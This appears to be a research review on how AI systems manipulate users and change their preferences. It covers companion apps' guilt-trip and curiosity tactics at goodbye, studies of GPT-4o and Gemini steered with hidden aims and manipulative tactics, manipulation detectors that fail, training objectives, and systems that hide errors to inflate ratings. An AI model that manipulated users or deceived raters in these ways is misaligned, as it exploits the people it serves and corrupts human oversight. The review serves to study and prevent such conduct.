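Some manipulation doesn't involve a faulty emotion or belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists ways someone called Irving might get Tonya to do what he wants. He could nag her, or use emotional blackmail by making it clear that he will sulk or withdraw his friendship if she refuses. Tonya's belief that he will sulk may be correct.

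Suppose the companion's user values leaving now at 6 and staying at 4. The reply ensures that the user will feel guilty if they leave, which reduces the value of leaving to 6 − 3 = 3, so they stay. They are right that they would feel guilty, and they want the same things as before. The change even passes the conditional ranking test, since an hour earlier the user would have agreed that they'd rather stay up than go to bed feeling awful.

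A change can follow from accurate beliefs and fixed fundamental preferences and still be objectionable, because the influencer made one of the options worse. The companion's reply did this by creating guilt, whereas bowel cancer would be dangerous even if the assistant had not mentioned it.

### Fear, guilt and praise that fit the facts

An emotional appeal can inform a choice, because emotions are about things and can be accurate. To fear something is to see it as dangerous, to feel guilty is to see oneself as having wronged someone, and to sympathise with someone is to see them as suffering. If an assistant reminds a user that they promised to ring their sister in hospital, the resulting guilt is a correct response to having let her down. A user who felt nothing on learning about the skipped test might not have taken in the danger, just as a smoker can recite the statistics on lung disease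 without grasping the risk.

An emotion can also be of the right kind but too strong or too weak. People take an alarmed tone as a sign of how worried to be, so it matters which users an assistant tends to sound alarmed with. Suppose a user thinks there is a 10% chance that they are at high risk of bowel cancer. If the assistant sounds alarmed with 90% of high-risk users and 10% of everyone else, its alarm multiplies the odds by nine, and the user should now put the chance at 50%. If it sounds alarmed with everyone, the same message could be just as frightening, but its alarm is no evidence and the user should stay at 10%.

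Flattery works in the same way. Pride in a business plan fits the facts if the plan is good, but an assistant's praise is a reason for pride only if the assistant would have praised a bad plan less. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 validated users' doubts whether or not they were justified, so it was a poor guide to whether pride was warranted. Shen and colleagues describe a more targeted use of flattery, in which a chatbot tells someone that they obviously make smart decisions and will therefore see the value of an offer. Even if the compliment is true, it gives the person no information about the offer.

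Sometimes an emotion is reasonable given what the person believes, but the belief is mistaken. For example, someone may feel guilty about leaving an AI companion because they think it will spend the night feeling lonely. Correcting that belief, perhaps by explaining that the program usually does nothing between messages, should relieve the guilt. If the person accepts the explanation and still feels guilty, the guilt no longer has a reason behind it.

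### Saying goodbye to a companion app

The companion's reply is based on real ones. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six popular companion apps respond to a goodbye. In 200 conversations with each app, GPT-4o played a user who exchanged four messages and then said it was leaving. Five of the apps responded with emotional manipulation in 374 of 1,000 conversations, with rates from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did, so companion apps don't have to behave like this.

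The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others were to imply that leaving would hurt the companion, to press for an answer, to hint at something the user would miss, and to role-play holding the user back. (A few replies just ignored the goodbye.)

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 adults chat with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. They randomly assigned Jessie's reply, and people could leave immediately or go on for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how inclined they would be to stop using such an app, from 0 to 100.

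| Reply to the goodbye | Average seconds stayed | Average messages sent | Inclination to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user by the arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains of getting no answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user and needs them | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

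Every manipulative reply kept people longer than the neutral one. Most of the extra stays were short, and they didn't mean that people had changed their minds about leaving. The researchers read 250 conversations in which someone had written back, and three quarters of these people had said again that they were going.

#### Why people stayed

Enjoyment doesn't seem to explain the hint's effect. In a follow-up with 1,160 adults, people who heard that Jessie had one more thing to say expected to enjoy continuing about as much as people who got a neutral farewell (both groups averaged about 57 out of 100), but they were much more curious (68 compared with 51). The hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15, so it didn't depend on building a relationship first.

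Guilt didn't explain it either, although some of the replies look designed to cause guilt. De Freitas and colleagues found that curiosity partly explained the hint's effect. Anger partly explained the effect of all the manipulative replies on how many messages people sent, but not on how long they stayed, apparently because annoyed people wrote a sharp reply and then left.

This mediation analysis has the usual weakness that the emotions weren't randomly assigned, and the researchers asked about them only after the conversation. The comparison of average curiosity and enjoyment is more reliable because it depends only on the study's random assignment.

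The questions about guilt may also have missed a milder form of it. Of the people who wrote back, 43% did so politely, and some reassured Jessie or offered to talk again later, even after Jessie had role-played grabbing them. People can try not to hurt a chatbot's feelings without reporting "remorse" afterwards. Fifteen minutes with an unfamiliar chatbot is also a poor test of guilt, because a user who has talked to the same companion every night for a year might respond very differently.

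Of the replies, the hint kept people longest. Curiosity fits the facts if there is something worth finding out, and people who stayed to hear what Jessie had to say were acting on a belief that it had something to say. If an app gives the same hint to everyone who tries to leave, the hint is no evidence for that belief. So the hint probably worked partly by creating a poorly supported belief, which a warning could correct. Consistent with this, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), an announcement of a talk on the research, reports that curiosity does less to keep people in the conversation when they think the companion means to manipulate them.

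People rated the hint as more manipulative than a neutral farewell but were no more inclined to stop using the app. A company that relied on complaints and cancellations to find its worst messages would therefore remove the arm-grabbing message and keep the hint.

### Advice with a hidden aim

Shen and colleagues studied changes in belief, rather than in behaviour such as chatting longer with a companion. In their study, PUPPET, 1,035 people in the US and UK each chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. For most participants, the researchers gave the model a hidden aim and suggested manipulative tactics for pursuing it. The aim was either harmful to the user, such as selling risky investments, or prosocial, meaning it served the user's interests. Before and after the conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how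 much they believed a related statement, such as that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the risk is high.

Harmful aims moved beliefs by about 10 points in the intended direction, while prosocial aims hardly moved them. The researchers suggest that many people already agreed with the prosocial view and so had little room to move. For example, someone who rates the benefits of rest at 90 on a 100-point scale can't rise by more than 10. To show that harm itself makes an aim more persuasive, the study would need to compare harmful and prosocial aims for which people's starting beliefs were equally far from the target.

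Giving the model a profile of the participant's personality, values and goals made no detectable difference. When the model had no hidden aim, beliefs hardly moved if it had the profile and rose by about 3 points if it didn't.

Shen and colleagues also ran four existing automated methods for detecting manipulation or persuasion on the conversations. The scores did not track how far people's beliefs moved. This is partly unsurprising, because a manipulation detector should flag a guilt trip even if it fails. But a developer who used such a detector to measure how much an AI system influences people would be misled. Language models asked to predict the belief change directly did better, with correlations of about 0.4 to 0.5 between the predicted and actual shifts.

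The experiment can't show how much the emotional tactics contributed, because every model with hidden aims also had tactics. Models with prosocial aims had tactics too but had little effect on people's beliefs, so the tactics were evidently not enough to shift beliefs in people who mostly agreed already.

### Do manipulative tactics predict influence?

Separating the effects of a model's tactics from those of its aim requires an experiment that varies the tactics but keeps the aim the same. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky fund, or chose between two invented food supplements. A third talked to a "steered" model, which had a covert goal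 and was told to use particular manipulative tactics. Another third talked to an unsteered model, which had the same kind of goal but was told not to deceive or make things up. The rest read cards whose arguments favoured one side.

In the policy conversations, the steered model used at least one of eight tactics in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% for the unsteered model. The tactics included appeals to fear and guilt, false promises and false urgency. If these tactics changed people's minds, the steered model should have been much more persuasive.

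On policy, both models changed opinions and gained petition signatures more often than the cards did, with no significant difference between the models. In finance, the steered model was better at strengthening a view people already leaned towards, but both models were about equally good at reversing a view and at getting people to stake part of their real bonus on the investment. Health was the only topic where steering made a clear difference to how many people switched sides. On that topic, the unsteered model was worse than the cards at strengthening existing views, perhaps because participants found the model repetitive and the cards, which looked like reviews from other people, unusually convincing.

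The researchers assigned the models at random, so this is good evidence that adding manipulative tactics often gains little. Shen and colleagues cite a similar result from an earlier experiment by Sabour and colleagues, where an AI with only a covert aim was nearly as effective as one that also had explicit psychological strategies. The steered model may have had less room for facts, which matter a good deal in AI persuasion on political questions.

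Akbulut and colleagues then examined which tactics were associated with influence. People were less likely to move towards the model's view, or to act on it, in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt. They were more likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model made them doubt their surroundings or maligned other groups.

These correlations are much weaker evidence than the comparison between models. A model may use guilt because someone is already resisting, rather than the guilt causing the resistance. The researchers also tested many combinations of tactics and outcomes without correcting for the number of tests. Still, the tactics that correlated with influence could easily work through beliefs. Someone who is told that a group is dishonest, or that official sources can't be trusted, has been given a claim about the world that evidence could show to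 be false.

Nobody in the experiment talked to an AI that presented both sides fairly, so the experiment can't show how much of the models' advantage came from manipulation of any kind. In finance, for example, people may have understood the funds better after asking questions about them.

Flattery was not among the eight tactics, and in PUPPET it was one suggested tactic among many. Neither study shows what flattery alone does to people's views.

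### Telling the two apart in practice

A developer can check an emotional message without deciding which account of manipulation is correct. A message that makes users feel guilty about closing an app implies that closing it leaves somebody worse off, so the developer can check whether it does. Fear needs a further check, because a real danger can be exaggerated. The developer could give the health assistant records from users at high risk and users at almost no risk, and see whether its messages are less alarming for the second group. If it frightens both groups equally, it is using fear to get bookings, even though some users will benefit.

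Another useful check is whether an emotional message would still work if the AI stated its purpose. The health assistant could tell the user, "I'm describing this in detail because I think you're underestimating the risk," and its message would lose little of its effect. A companion that added "I'm saying this so that you'll stay longer" would probably lose much of its influence. This check misses emotional blackmail, which can work even when the AI is completely honest about its purpose, so the developer must also ask whether the message itself created the consequence that the user is trying to avoid.

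The experiments did not test whether the people they influenced endorsed the change once they knew how it came about. De Freitas and colleagues asked people who had read a short exchange about giving up the app, but did not ask those who had stayed to talk. Shen and colleagues revealed the hidden aim and asked participants whether it was morally wrong, but only after taking their last measurement of belief. Akbulut and colleagues explained the deception only after recording people's choices. The last two studies could have tested endorsement by taking one more rating after the explanation, much as Salvi and colleagues gave people a second chance to keep or give up a book.

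A later interview would add something that an immediate rating can't, because people who are still frightened or embarrassed are poor judges of what made them feel that way. But later regret isn't decisive either. A user whose fear has worn off by the morning of the screening test may wish they had never booked it, though their risk of cancer hasn't changed. The researcher should remind them of that risk before asking whether they are glad the assistant spoke up.

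## Which changes resist the division into belief and preference?

The division is hardest to apply when people find out what they like, notice a different feature of something they already knew about, or change their values because of an argument. In each case, a new belief and a new preference could lead to the same choices. Some economists deny that fundamental preferences change at all. If they are right, the shopper who came to want coffee maker B after weeks of pictures had only changed a belief.

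### Could every change of taste be a change of information?

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, recommend assuming that tastes are stable over time and the same for everyone. When behaviour changes, they look for a change in prices, incomes, knowledge or skill. They make this assumption without claiming to have proved it, because economists who attribute a change to taste tend to stop looking for its cause.

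They treat the things people buy as ingredients. People combine goods, time and skill to produce what they really want, such as the appreciation of music. Utility then depends on appreciation $M$ and on other products of this kind, $Z$:

$$U = U(M, Z), \qquad M = M(t, S)$$

Here $t$ is the time spent listening and $S$ is the listener's skill, which grows with practice. Suppose a beginner needs 30 minutes of jazz to get one unit of appreciation, and an experienced listener needs 10. Experienced listeners therefore choose to get more appreciation, as people buy more of most goods when prices fall, but the function $U$ has not changed.

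Each use of heroin makes euphoria harder to produce later. A user who is reluctant to give up euphoria even as it becomes harder to produce will take more of the drug while getting less from it. This is an alternative explanation for why people use something more as they enjoy it less, and it doesn't require any change in what they want. Stigler and Becker accept the uncomfortable consequence that someone who correctly foresees all the effects of heroin and still takes it is better off than if they had been prevented.

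They explain advertising in a similar way. What a household gets from a product depends partly on what it knows about the product, and this knowledge may be "real or fancied". On this view, the shopper came to believe from the pictures of B that a B that lasts would provide twice as much of something they had always wanted, perhaps a kitchen that guests admire.

Even if this is right, it doesn't make the pictures harmless. A picture of a sunlit kitchen is hardly a reason to think that guests will admire B, so the shopper's belief would still have changed non-rationally. We would lose the distinction between changes in belief and changes in fundamental preference, but we would still need the distinction between changes based on reasons and changes that aren't.

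The view is hard to test because an economist can explain almost any change by supposing that people want some unseen product, such as euphoria or social distinction, and that the cost of producing it has changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is very difficult to determine how households turn goods into what they want. Heroin, puberty and pregnancy also all act on the brain, and it would be surprising if none of them ever affected what people want for its own sake.

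Lang and van der Torre, in *From Belief Change to Preference Change*, argue more modestly that events often change preferences by changing beliefs first. In their example, someone wants to eat a plate of sushi, learns that the fish is old, and no longer wants it. The person still prefers fresh sushi to nothing and nothing to old sushi, so only the derived preference about this plate has changed.

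Lang and van der Torre also show that, under certain assumptions, learning something you already took for granted leaves this kind of preference unchanged. If hearing yet again that the sushi is fresh makes someone want it more, another process may be at work. (The result is only a rough guide, because their model leaves out degrees of belief, and a reminder can make a person surer.)

They accept that tastes can change too, as when someone tires of a favourite mustard. They also point out that whether a preference has changed can depend on how we describe the options. If the only outcomes we list are "eats the sushi" and "doesn't eat it", the person's ranking did change. It stays the same only if the outcomes also specify whether the fish is fresh.

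### Theories that let tastes change

Bradley (2007), in *The kinematics of belief and desire*, distinguishes changes in belief from changes in taste and works out how preferences should respond to belief. Suppose a dinner guest would rather bring white wine if the hosts are serving fish, and red if they are serving meat. The guest phones and learns that it's fish. They should now simply adopt the preference they already had on that supposition. In symbols, for any options $X$ and $Y$,

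$$X \succeq_A Y \iff X \succeq^*_A Y$$

where $\succeq_A$ is the person's ranking on the supposition that $A$ is true, and the star marks their ranking after the change. This is the same idea as checking a new ranking against the old conditional one. Bradley shows that a person who satisfies it, along with some standard conditions of rationality, must revise their preferences by a generalised form of Bayesian updating.

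The condition can fail because of *how* someone learns a fact. Bradley's examples are finding out what heavy drinking does by drinking heavily, and discovering a poisonous snake in the house by standing on it. Either experience may change a person in ways that the fact alone doesn't justify.

*Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (Bradley, 2008) compares the view that tastes are fixed to more flexible alternatives. In the strictest model, only a person's information changes. A looser model also lets their prior beliefs change, and the most general one lets their fundamental desires change too. This general model can represent the shopper who saw the pictures, but it doesn't explain why a lasting B went from 10 to 20. It takes that change as given and is used to work out what else should change with it. *Preference change and conservatism* (Grüne-Yanoff, 2013) criticises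 Bradley's approach as unrealistic and says that it neglects an important way in which preferences change.

Franz Dietrich and Christian List try to explain where the changes come from. They start from the idea that an option has many properties, but only some of them motivate a person at any one time. Preferences can change when different properties become motivating, even if the person has learned nothing. Dietrich and List (2011), in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, write the utility of an option $x$ as

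$$u_S(x) = \sum_{j \in S} v_j(x_j)$$

where $S$ is the set of features that currently motivate the person and $v_j(x_j)$ is the value they place on how $x$ does on feature $j$. Suppose a buyer gives a large SUV 8 for convenience and 3 for energy efficiency, and gives a small car 5 and 7. If only convenience motivates them, they prefer the SUV by 8 to 5. Once efficiency motivates them too, they prefer the small car by 12 to 11. They knew all along that SUVs burn a lot of fuel.

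Dietrich and List think that something like this made small cars more popular as climate change became a political issue. But they only presume that the effect would remain after allowing for fuel prices, and some buyers may have learned new facts about the climate. Their example of someone who gives up racist preferences after bonding with a neighbour of a different race seems a poor choice, because getting to know the neighbour would provide plenty of evidence against racist beliefs.

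In *Where do preferences come from?*, Dietrich and List (2013) give a better argument against explaining all preference change by information. People don't usually unlearn facts, but they do switch back and forth between preferences as their surroundings change. They describe a man fighting alcoholism who stays out of a bar because he predicts that the tempting properties of wine will reverse his preference once he is inside. He doesn't expect to learn anything about wine there.

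A defender of stable tastes could say that "wine in a bar" and "wine at home" are different options, and that the drinker's ranking of them never changes. Dietrich and List reply that explaining every such switch this way would require people to have beliefs and preferences about an implausibly large number of finely divided options.

Their own theory also holds fixed the person's ranking of combinations of properties, which limits the changes it can explain. Someone who counts mathematics against a university course can become indifferent to mathematics when it stops motivating them, but can't come to love it. The theory also needs independent evidence about what motivates people, since otherwise it would fit any choice. One possible restriction is that at most three properties motivate a person at once. The person could then sort options into at most 2³ = 8 ranks, which an experiment could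 check.

### Trying something new

Someone who dislikes jazz in January and loves it in February may have found out that they like it, learned to hear more in it, or come to like it through mere exposure. The change could be in a belief about their own taste, a skill, or a fundamental preference, and they would buy the same records in each case.

The conditional ranking is little help here because the "evidence" is the person's own enjoyment, which the influence may have produced. Nearly everyone would agree in January that if they were going to enjoy jazz, they'd buy jazz records. The February purchases match that ranking whether the month of listening revealed the enjoyment or created it.

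Researchers could run a better test by randomly assigning people to a month of jazz or a month of folk music, then giving everyone plenty of both. The two groups should end up with similar tastes on average if people were discovering fixed tastes, but a difference should remain if the first month shaped them. The jazz group's head start in learning to follow jazz would complicate the comparison. Researchers could allow for this by testing listening skill, such as whether people can follow a theme through a solo.

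Whether people endorse the change is a separate matter. Most would be happy with a new taste for jazz however they got it. We may blame a casino more for creating someone's taste for gambling than for revealing it, but the gambler might want to be rid of the taste in either case.

### The same facts in a different light

Framing means presenting the same facts in a different way, such as telling a patient the chance of survival instead of the matching chance of death. Dietrich and List treat two such descriptions as different properties, because one can influence a person when the other doesn't. Framing shifts a person's attention, which changes how much weight they give a feature.

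A frame can also carry information. A doctor who chooses to talk about survival may be hinting that the treatment is a good one, and a patient who picks up the hint has changed a belief. If the patient knows that a computer chose the wording at random, the wording gives no information about the treatment, and any remaining effect must have another cause.

If the frame carries no information, any change it causes in the person's ranking fails the conditional ranking test. But the test is too strict when the frame is a useful reminder. The car buyer who had forgotten about fuel consumption may be grateful to someone who mentions it, because they care about it.

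A fairer check is to ask what the person would choose after considering all the relevant features. The buyer in the example would choose the small car by 12 to 11, so the reminder corrected an oversight. If they had instead given the SUV 10 for convenience, they would choose the SUV by 13 to 12 after considering both features. An advertisement that made them think only about fuel would then have led them away from the car they would choose on reflection.

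However, someone still has to decide which features to list. A list with five points about the environment and one about comfort is itself a frame. Dietrich and List cite the political scientist William Riker, who argued that a clever politician can win support by changing which aspects of a policy voters attend to. Such a politician need not lie or present new facts.

It isn't clear whether a shift of attention counts as a change in fundamental preference. Dietrich and List point out that their theory has two interpretations. In the first, the buyer sees the same two cars throughout and changes which one they prefer. In the second, the buyer's preferences apply to the cars as the buyer perceives them, so the preferences stay the same and only the perception changes. Both interpretations predict the same choices, and Dietrich and List suggest that psychology may have to decide between them.

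### True evidence that serves the sender

Selected evidence raises a different difficulty, because it clearly changes only a belief, and the person may have reasoned perfectly. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor trying to persuade a judge. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and considers both mistakes equally bad, so the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. Both initially think there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty.

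The prosecutor chooses what kind of investigation to carry out and must report its result honestly. With no investigation, the judge always acquits. With a perfect investigation, the judge would convict 30% of defendants, all of them guilty. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones.

Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, and the investigation points to all of them. It also points to 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge, who knows how the investigation works, applies Bayes' theorem:

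$$p(\text{guilty} \mid \text{points to guilt}) = \frac{0.3 \times 1}{0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times \frac{3}{7}} = \frac{0.3}{0.6} = 0.5$$

That is just enough to convict. The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants, despite knowing that only 30% are guilty.

Only the prosecutor benefits from the investigation. Without it, the judge could acquit everyone and be right in 70 cases out of 100. With it, the judge correctly convicts 30 people and correctly acquits 40, which is also 70.

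A shop that could design its own durability test could do the same. Coffee maker B has a 0.4 chance of lasting, and the shopper buys it if the chance reaches 0.6. The best test for the shop would pass every machine that lasts and four in nine of those that break. A pass would then raise the chance to exactly 0.6, and the shop would sell B two thirds of the time, compared with 40% under a perfect test.

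This works because the decision is all or nothing. If the judge instead set a fine in proportion to the probability of guilt, the average fine would be the same after any honest investigation, because the judge's estimates must average 30%. Purchases and votes are more like verdicts than fines, so they are open to this kind of persuasion.

The judge's change of mind fully passes the conditional ranking test, because before the investigation the judge would have agreed to convict on this result. The prosecutor also hid nothing, unlike a shop that shows three good test results and leaves out seven bad ones. The shopper would reconsider on learning how the shop picked those results, but the judge already knows how the investigation works. The judge could still object that a better investigation was available. To find a fault here, we have to ask whether the person would endorse how somebody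 selected their evidence, as well as what they concluded from it. Fact-checking an AI system's claims, as researchers have done in persuasion experiments, would not reveal this problem.

### Wanting only what is available

In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story to discuss adaptive preferences, which people form or change to fit the options they have. The fox has changed a belief if he now thinks the grapes are sour, but a preference if he knows they are sweet and has stopped liking sweet grapes. Offering him a bet on how sweet they are would help to show which has changed.

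In both cases, the change happens because the grapes are out of reach, which is no evidence of how they taste. Beforehand, the fox might have said, "If I can't reach them, I'll stop jumping, but I'd still like to have them." Giving up the attempt is consistent with that conditional preference, but despising the grapes isn't.

Elster worried about theories of justice based only on whether people get what they want. By that standard, the fox loses nothing if he never gets the grapes, since he no longer wants them. The same worry applies to judging how well a service treats people by how satisfied they are with what it offers.

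But adapting isn't always a mistake. Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* argues that many preferences philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. Suppose a runner with a damaged knee takes up swimming and comes to prefer it. She knows the injury changed her preference, and she's glad it did. The fox, by contrast, might well want the grapes again if someone explained why he thinks they are sour.

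Endorsement separates these two, but it works less well for someone who has grown used to having very little. They may sincerely say they don't want more, even after learning how they came to feel that way. Offering them the missing option and seeing whether they take it would help, but someone who turns it down may only have adapted too thoroughly to change back. In *Three Analyses of Sour Grapes*, Hill finds that existing theories of preference change do not adequately explain cases like these.

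### Changing values by argument

Someone who objects to cruelty to dogs but not to pigs may change their mind after failing to find a relevant difference. If they learned that pigs suffer as much as dogs do, a belief changed. But if they already knew this and had never connected it to their concern for dogs, they gained no new evidence, and their values seem to have changed.

The conditional ranking test handles valid arguments badly. In Bradley's framework, a rational person never learns a logical truth, because they are already certain of it. A perfect reasoner would also learn nothing from a valid argument, because its conclusion already follows from its premises. The test therefore fails anyone whose ranking changes because of such an argument, although this looks like one of the most reasonable ways to change. The test is at fault here, since real people often don't notice what follows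 from their own views.

One could repair it by treating "I have thought about this argument and can't find anything wrong with it" as a kind of evidence. But someone can also find nothing wrong with a clever bad argument. Hearing the best reply would give them some protection, if they can judge it.

The argument shows that two attitudes conflict, but not which one to give up. One person might start caring about cruelty to pigs, while another might stop caring about cruelty to dogs. Both would then be consistent, so consistency can't explain why most of us think only the first has improved.

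Dietrich and List contrast Hume, who thought reason cannot judge people's ultimate ends, with Kant, who thought it can. They show how to add a Kantian requirement to their own theory by comparing the properties that motivate a person with those that *ought* to. A utilitarian, for example, would say that the welfare of everyone affected ought to count. This makes the disagreement easier to state, but one still has to defend the chosen standard. A Humean will say that the person who starts to care about cruelty to pigs has changed in a way we like, while a Kantian may say that they have corrected a mistake.

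They may well endorse the change afterwards, and they might have accepted it beforehand if they wanted to hear good arguments and follow them. That wish would be a meta-preference, and it would let someone who agrees with Hume welcome the change without calling it a correction.

### Experiences nobody can judge in advance

The philosopher L. A. Paul calls some experiences "transformative", such as having a first child. A person can't know beforehand what such an experience will be like for them, and it may also change what they care about. A single process may therefore change beliefs and fundamental preferences together.

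The conditional ranking test gives no answer here, because the earlier self can't imagine what parenthood is like and so can't say how they would rank their options if they knew. Asking parents helps a little, but they may approve only because having children changed them. Paul suggests that people can instead choose based on whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become. The earlier self can make that choice, although it doesn't show that the later self's values are better.

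### What a finer description can settle

A finer description is useful when it identifies a belief that researchers can check. Asking whether the person thought the fish was fresh settles the sushi case. In the judge's case, a finer description settles what changed in the judge's mind, and the only remaining dispute is about what the prosecutor owed the judge. With suitable experiments, finer descriptions could also settle many cases of people trying new music and some cases of sour grapes.

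But we can always explain away a preference change by describing the options finely enough. We could say that "B after a month of pictures" is a different product from "B", and that the shopper always had preferences about both. We learn nothing about the shopper this way. It seems reasonable to add a distinction only if something besides the changed choice suggests that the person draws it. If the shopper says that B will impress guests, would bet on it, and loses interest on learning that guests don't notice coffee makers, then Stigler and Becker's explanation is a good one. If none of this is true, it is simpler to say that the shopper came to like B more.

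Shifts of attention remain disputed because two accounts of the buyer's mind fit every choice the buyer makes. We can often find out what a person would choose with all the features in view, even without deciding between those accounts. Moral argument is harder because people disagree about whether there can be reasons to value one thing over another, and no amount of detail about someone's psychology would settle that. A first-time parent may have had no earlier ranking to describe.

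## Can an AI system be built to inform people without reshaping their preferences?

The methods proposed so far can't reliably produce an AI system that informs people without reshaping their preferences. Designers can stop rewarding an assistant for changing what people fundamentally want, but only if they can measure those wants separately from beliefs. Even then, the assistant may change them by accident. Written rules are easier to apply, but they mostly restrict how a system may influence people, so an assistant can follow them and still change someone's preferences.

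The shop's assistant could sell coffee maker B by citing durability tests, giving empty assurances or showing pictures for weeks. A good method would keep rewarding the assistant for citing the tests and stop rewarding it for the other two.

### Rewarding only some causal paths

In a diagram of the assistant's influence, two paths run from its message to the purchase. One passes through the shopper's estimate of how likely B is to last, and the other through the utility the shopper assigns to a lasting B. If the assistant earns a reward for each sale, both paths lead to a reward.

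Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, proposed a way to reward only the first. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by acting on it deliberately. People's preferences are an example. The designers choose a default action, such as showing the shopper nothing. They then score each action as if the delicate part had developed as it would have under the default:

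$$\text{score}(a) = R(a, Z_{\bar a})$$

Here $a$ is what the system did, $\bar a$ is the default action, and $Z_{\bar a}$ is the state the delicate part would have been in under $\bar a$. For the shopper, $Z_{\bar a}$ is a utility of 10 for a B that lasts. With the test results, B is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, which beats A's 6, so the assistant gets credit for a sale. With the pictures, B is worth only 0.4 × 10 = 4. The assistant then gets no credit, even though the real shopper bought B, so it no longer has a reason to show the pictures.

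To calculate this, the designers need a correct causal diagram and must know the shopper's estimate and utility separately. They also have to work out what a shopper with the new estimate and the old utility would have chosen. Nobody can observe that choice, a problem that also arises in mediation analysis. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that experiments generally can't identify these effects over more than one step, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions.

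The designers also have to decide what counts as delicate. Farquhar and colleagues suggest political beliefs as a possible example. If beliefs count, the method cuts both paths, and the assistant gains nothing by showing the test results. If beliefs don't count, the empty assurances still lead to a sale, because they also raise the estimate to 0.8. The method can separate beliefs from preferences, but it treats a belief based on evidence the same as one based on repetition unless the designers put that distinction into the diagram.

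#### Influence nobody rewarded

Farquhar and colleagues tested the idea in two simulations. In the first, an agent heads for a melting ice cream. A person is blocking the short route, which earns a reward of 10, while the long route earns 1. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short route. The agent with the path-specific objective takes the long route, because its training scores every route as if the person were still there.

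The researchers then made a tenth of the agent's actions random. The agent sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short route. The researchers think this flexibility is often desirable, but it is less comfortable when the delicate state is someone's taste. A shop's AI assistant could accidentally give a customer a new craving and then deliberately sell them things to satisfy it.

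The second simulation modeled a recommender whose users become more interested in whatever they see. The new objective slowed the drift in their preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and it added less than 15% to the training time. But the drift continued. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they repeatedly showed users the same topics.

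The method is therefore safe only if the delicate state is stable in Farquhar and colleagues' sense, meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since people hear from many sides. Tastes seem less likely to be stable, because mere exposure can change them without anyone trying.

An assistant can even push people away from the preferences it serves. The one that encouraged the would-be poet did this, although it gained nothing when he came to hate the life. Under the formal definition of intention used in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), an agent intends an outcome only if a path runs from its decision through that outcome to its reward. Cutting that path removes the intention, but the assistant could still make the poet unhappy, and he may not care whether it intended to.

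### Scoring choices under correct beliefs

Carroll and colleagues briefly suggest a different score, which would value each outcome as the person would if their beliefs were correct. An assistant scored this way could gain nothing by deceiving people. The researchers give no algorithm for the score and didn't test it, but the coffee maker example shows what it would do.

Suppose a well-informed estimate that B will last is 0.8 in the case with test results and 0.4 in the other two. These are the values each method would give to B, where anything above 6 rewards the sale:

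| How B's value is calculated | Tests | Empty assurances | Pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the shopper's actual beliefs and utilities | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 0.4 × 20 = 8 |
| With the original utility | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 0.4 × 10 = 4 |
| With correct beliefs | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 0.4 × 10 = 4 | 0.4 × 20 = 8 |
| With both | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 0.4 × 10 = 4 | 0.4 × 10 = 4 |

Correct beliefs block the assurances but not the pictures, and the path-specific objective does the reverse. Only combining the two gives the right answer in all three cases.

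The combination also helps with true but selected evidence. The shop in the earlier example designed a durability test to pass some machines that break. If we score the shopper's choices by how the machines really turn out, that test is worth 6 on average, no more than always keeping A. A perfect test is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.6. An assistant trained on this score would choose the perfect test, even though it sells fewer machines.

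The obvious problem is that someone has to know which beliefs are correct. A laboratory can test beliefs about coffee makers, but beliefs about immigration policy are much harder to check. Carroll and colleagues note that modelling beliefs separately still involves value judgements, and doubt that people's "true" reward functions will ever be accessible.

The score also depends only on the shopper's final choice. If B really has a 0.8 chance of lasting, an assistant could skip the tests, repeat its assurances until the shopper gives in, and still score 8. Designers who object to manipulating a shopper, even into a good purchase, also need a rule about how the assistant may persuade.

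### Raters who see only part of what happened

The theory is more developed for the narrower problem of how people's mistaken beliefs corrupt the ratings used to train an AI system. Lang and colleagues identify two ways training goes wrong when raters see only part of what happened.

In "deceptive inflation", the system makes its work look better than it is, as when it hides an error message. In "overjustification", it gives up too much real value to make a good impression. Suppose a quiet installation is worth 10 to a user, who can't tell whether it worked and rates it 6. A version that prints pages of logs is worth only 8 because it wastes some of the user's time, but the user can see that it worked and rates it 8. Training on these ratings rewards the system for informing the user, so it favours the second version, which gives the user more accurate beliefs but a worse service.

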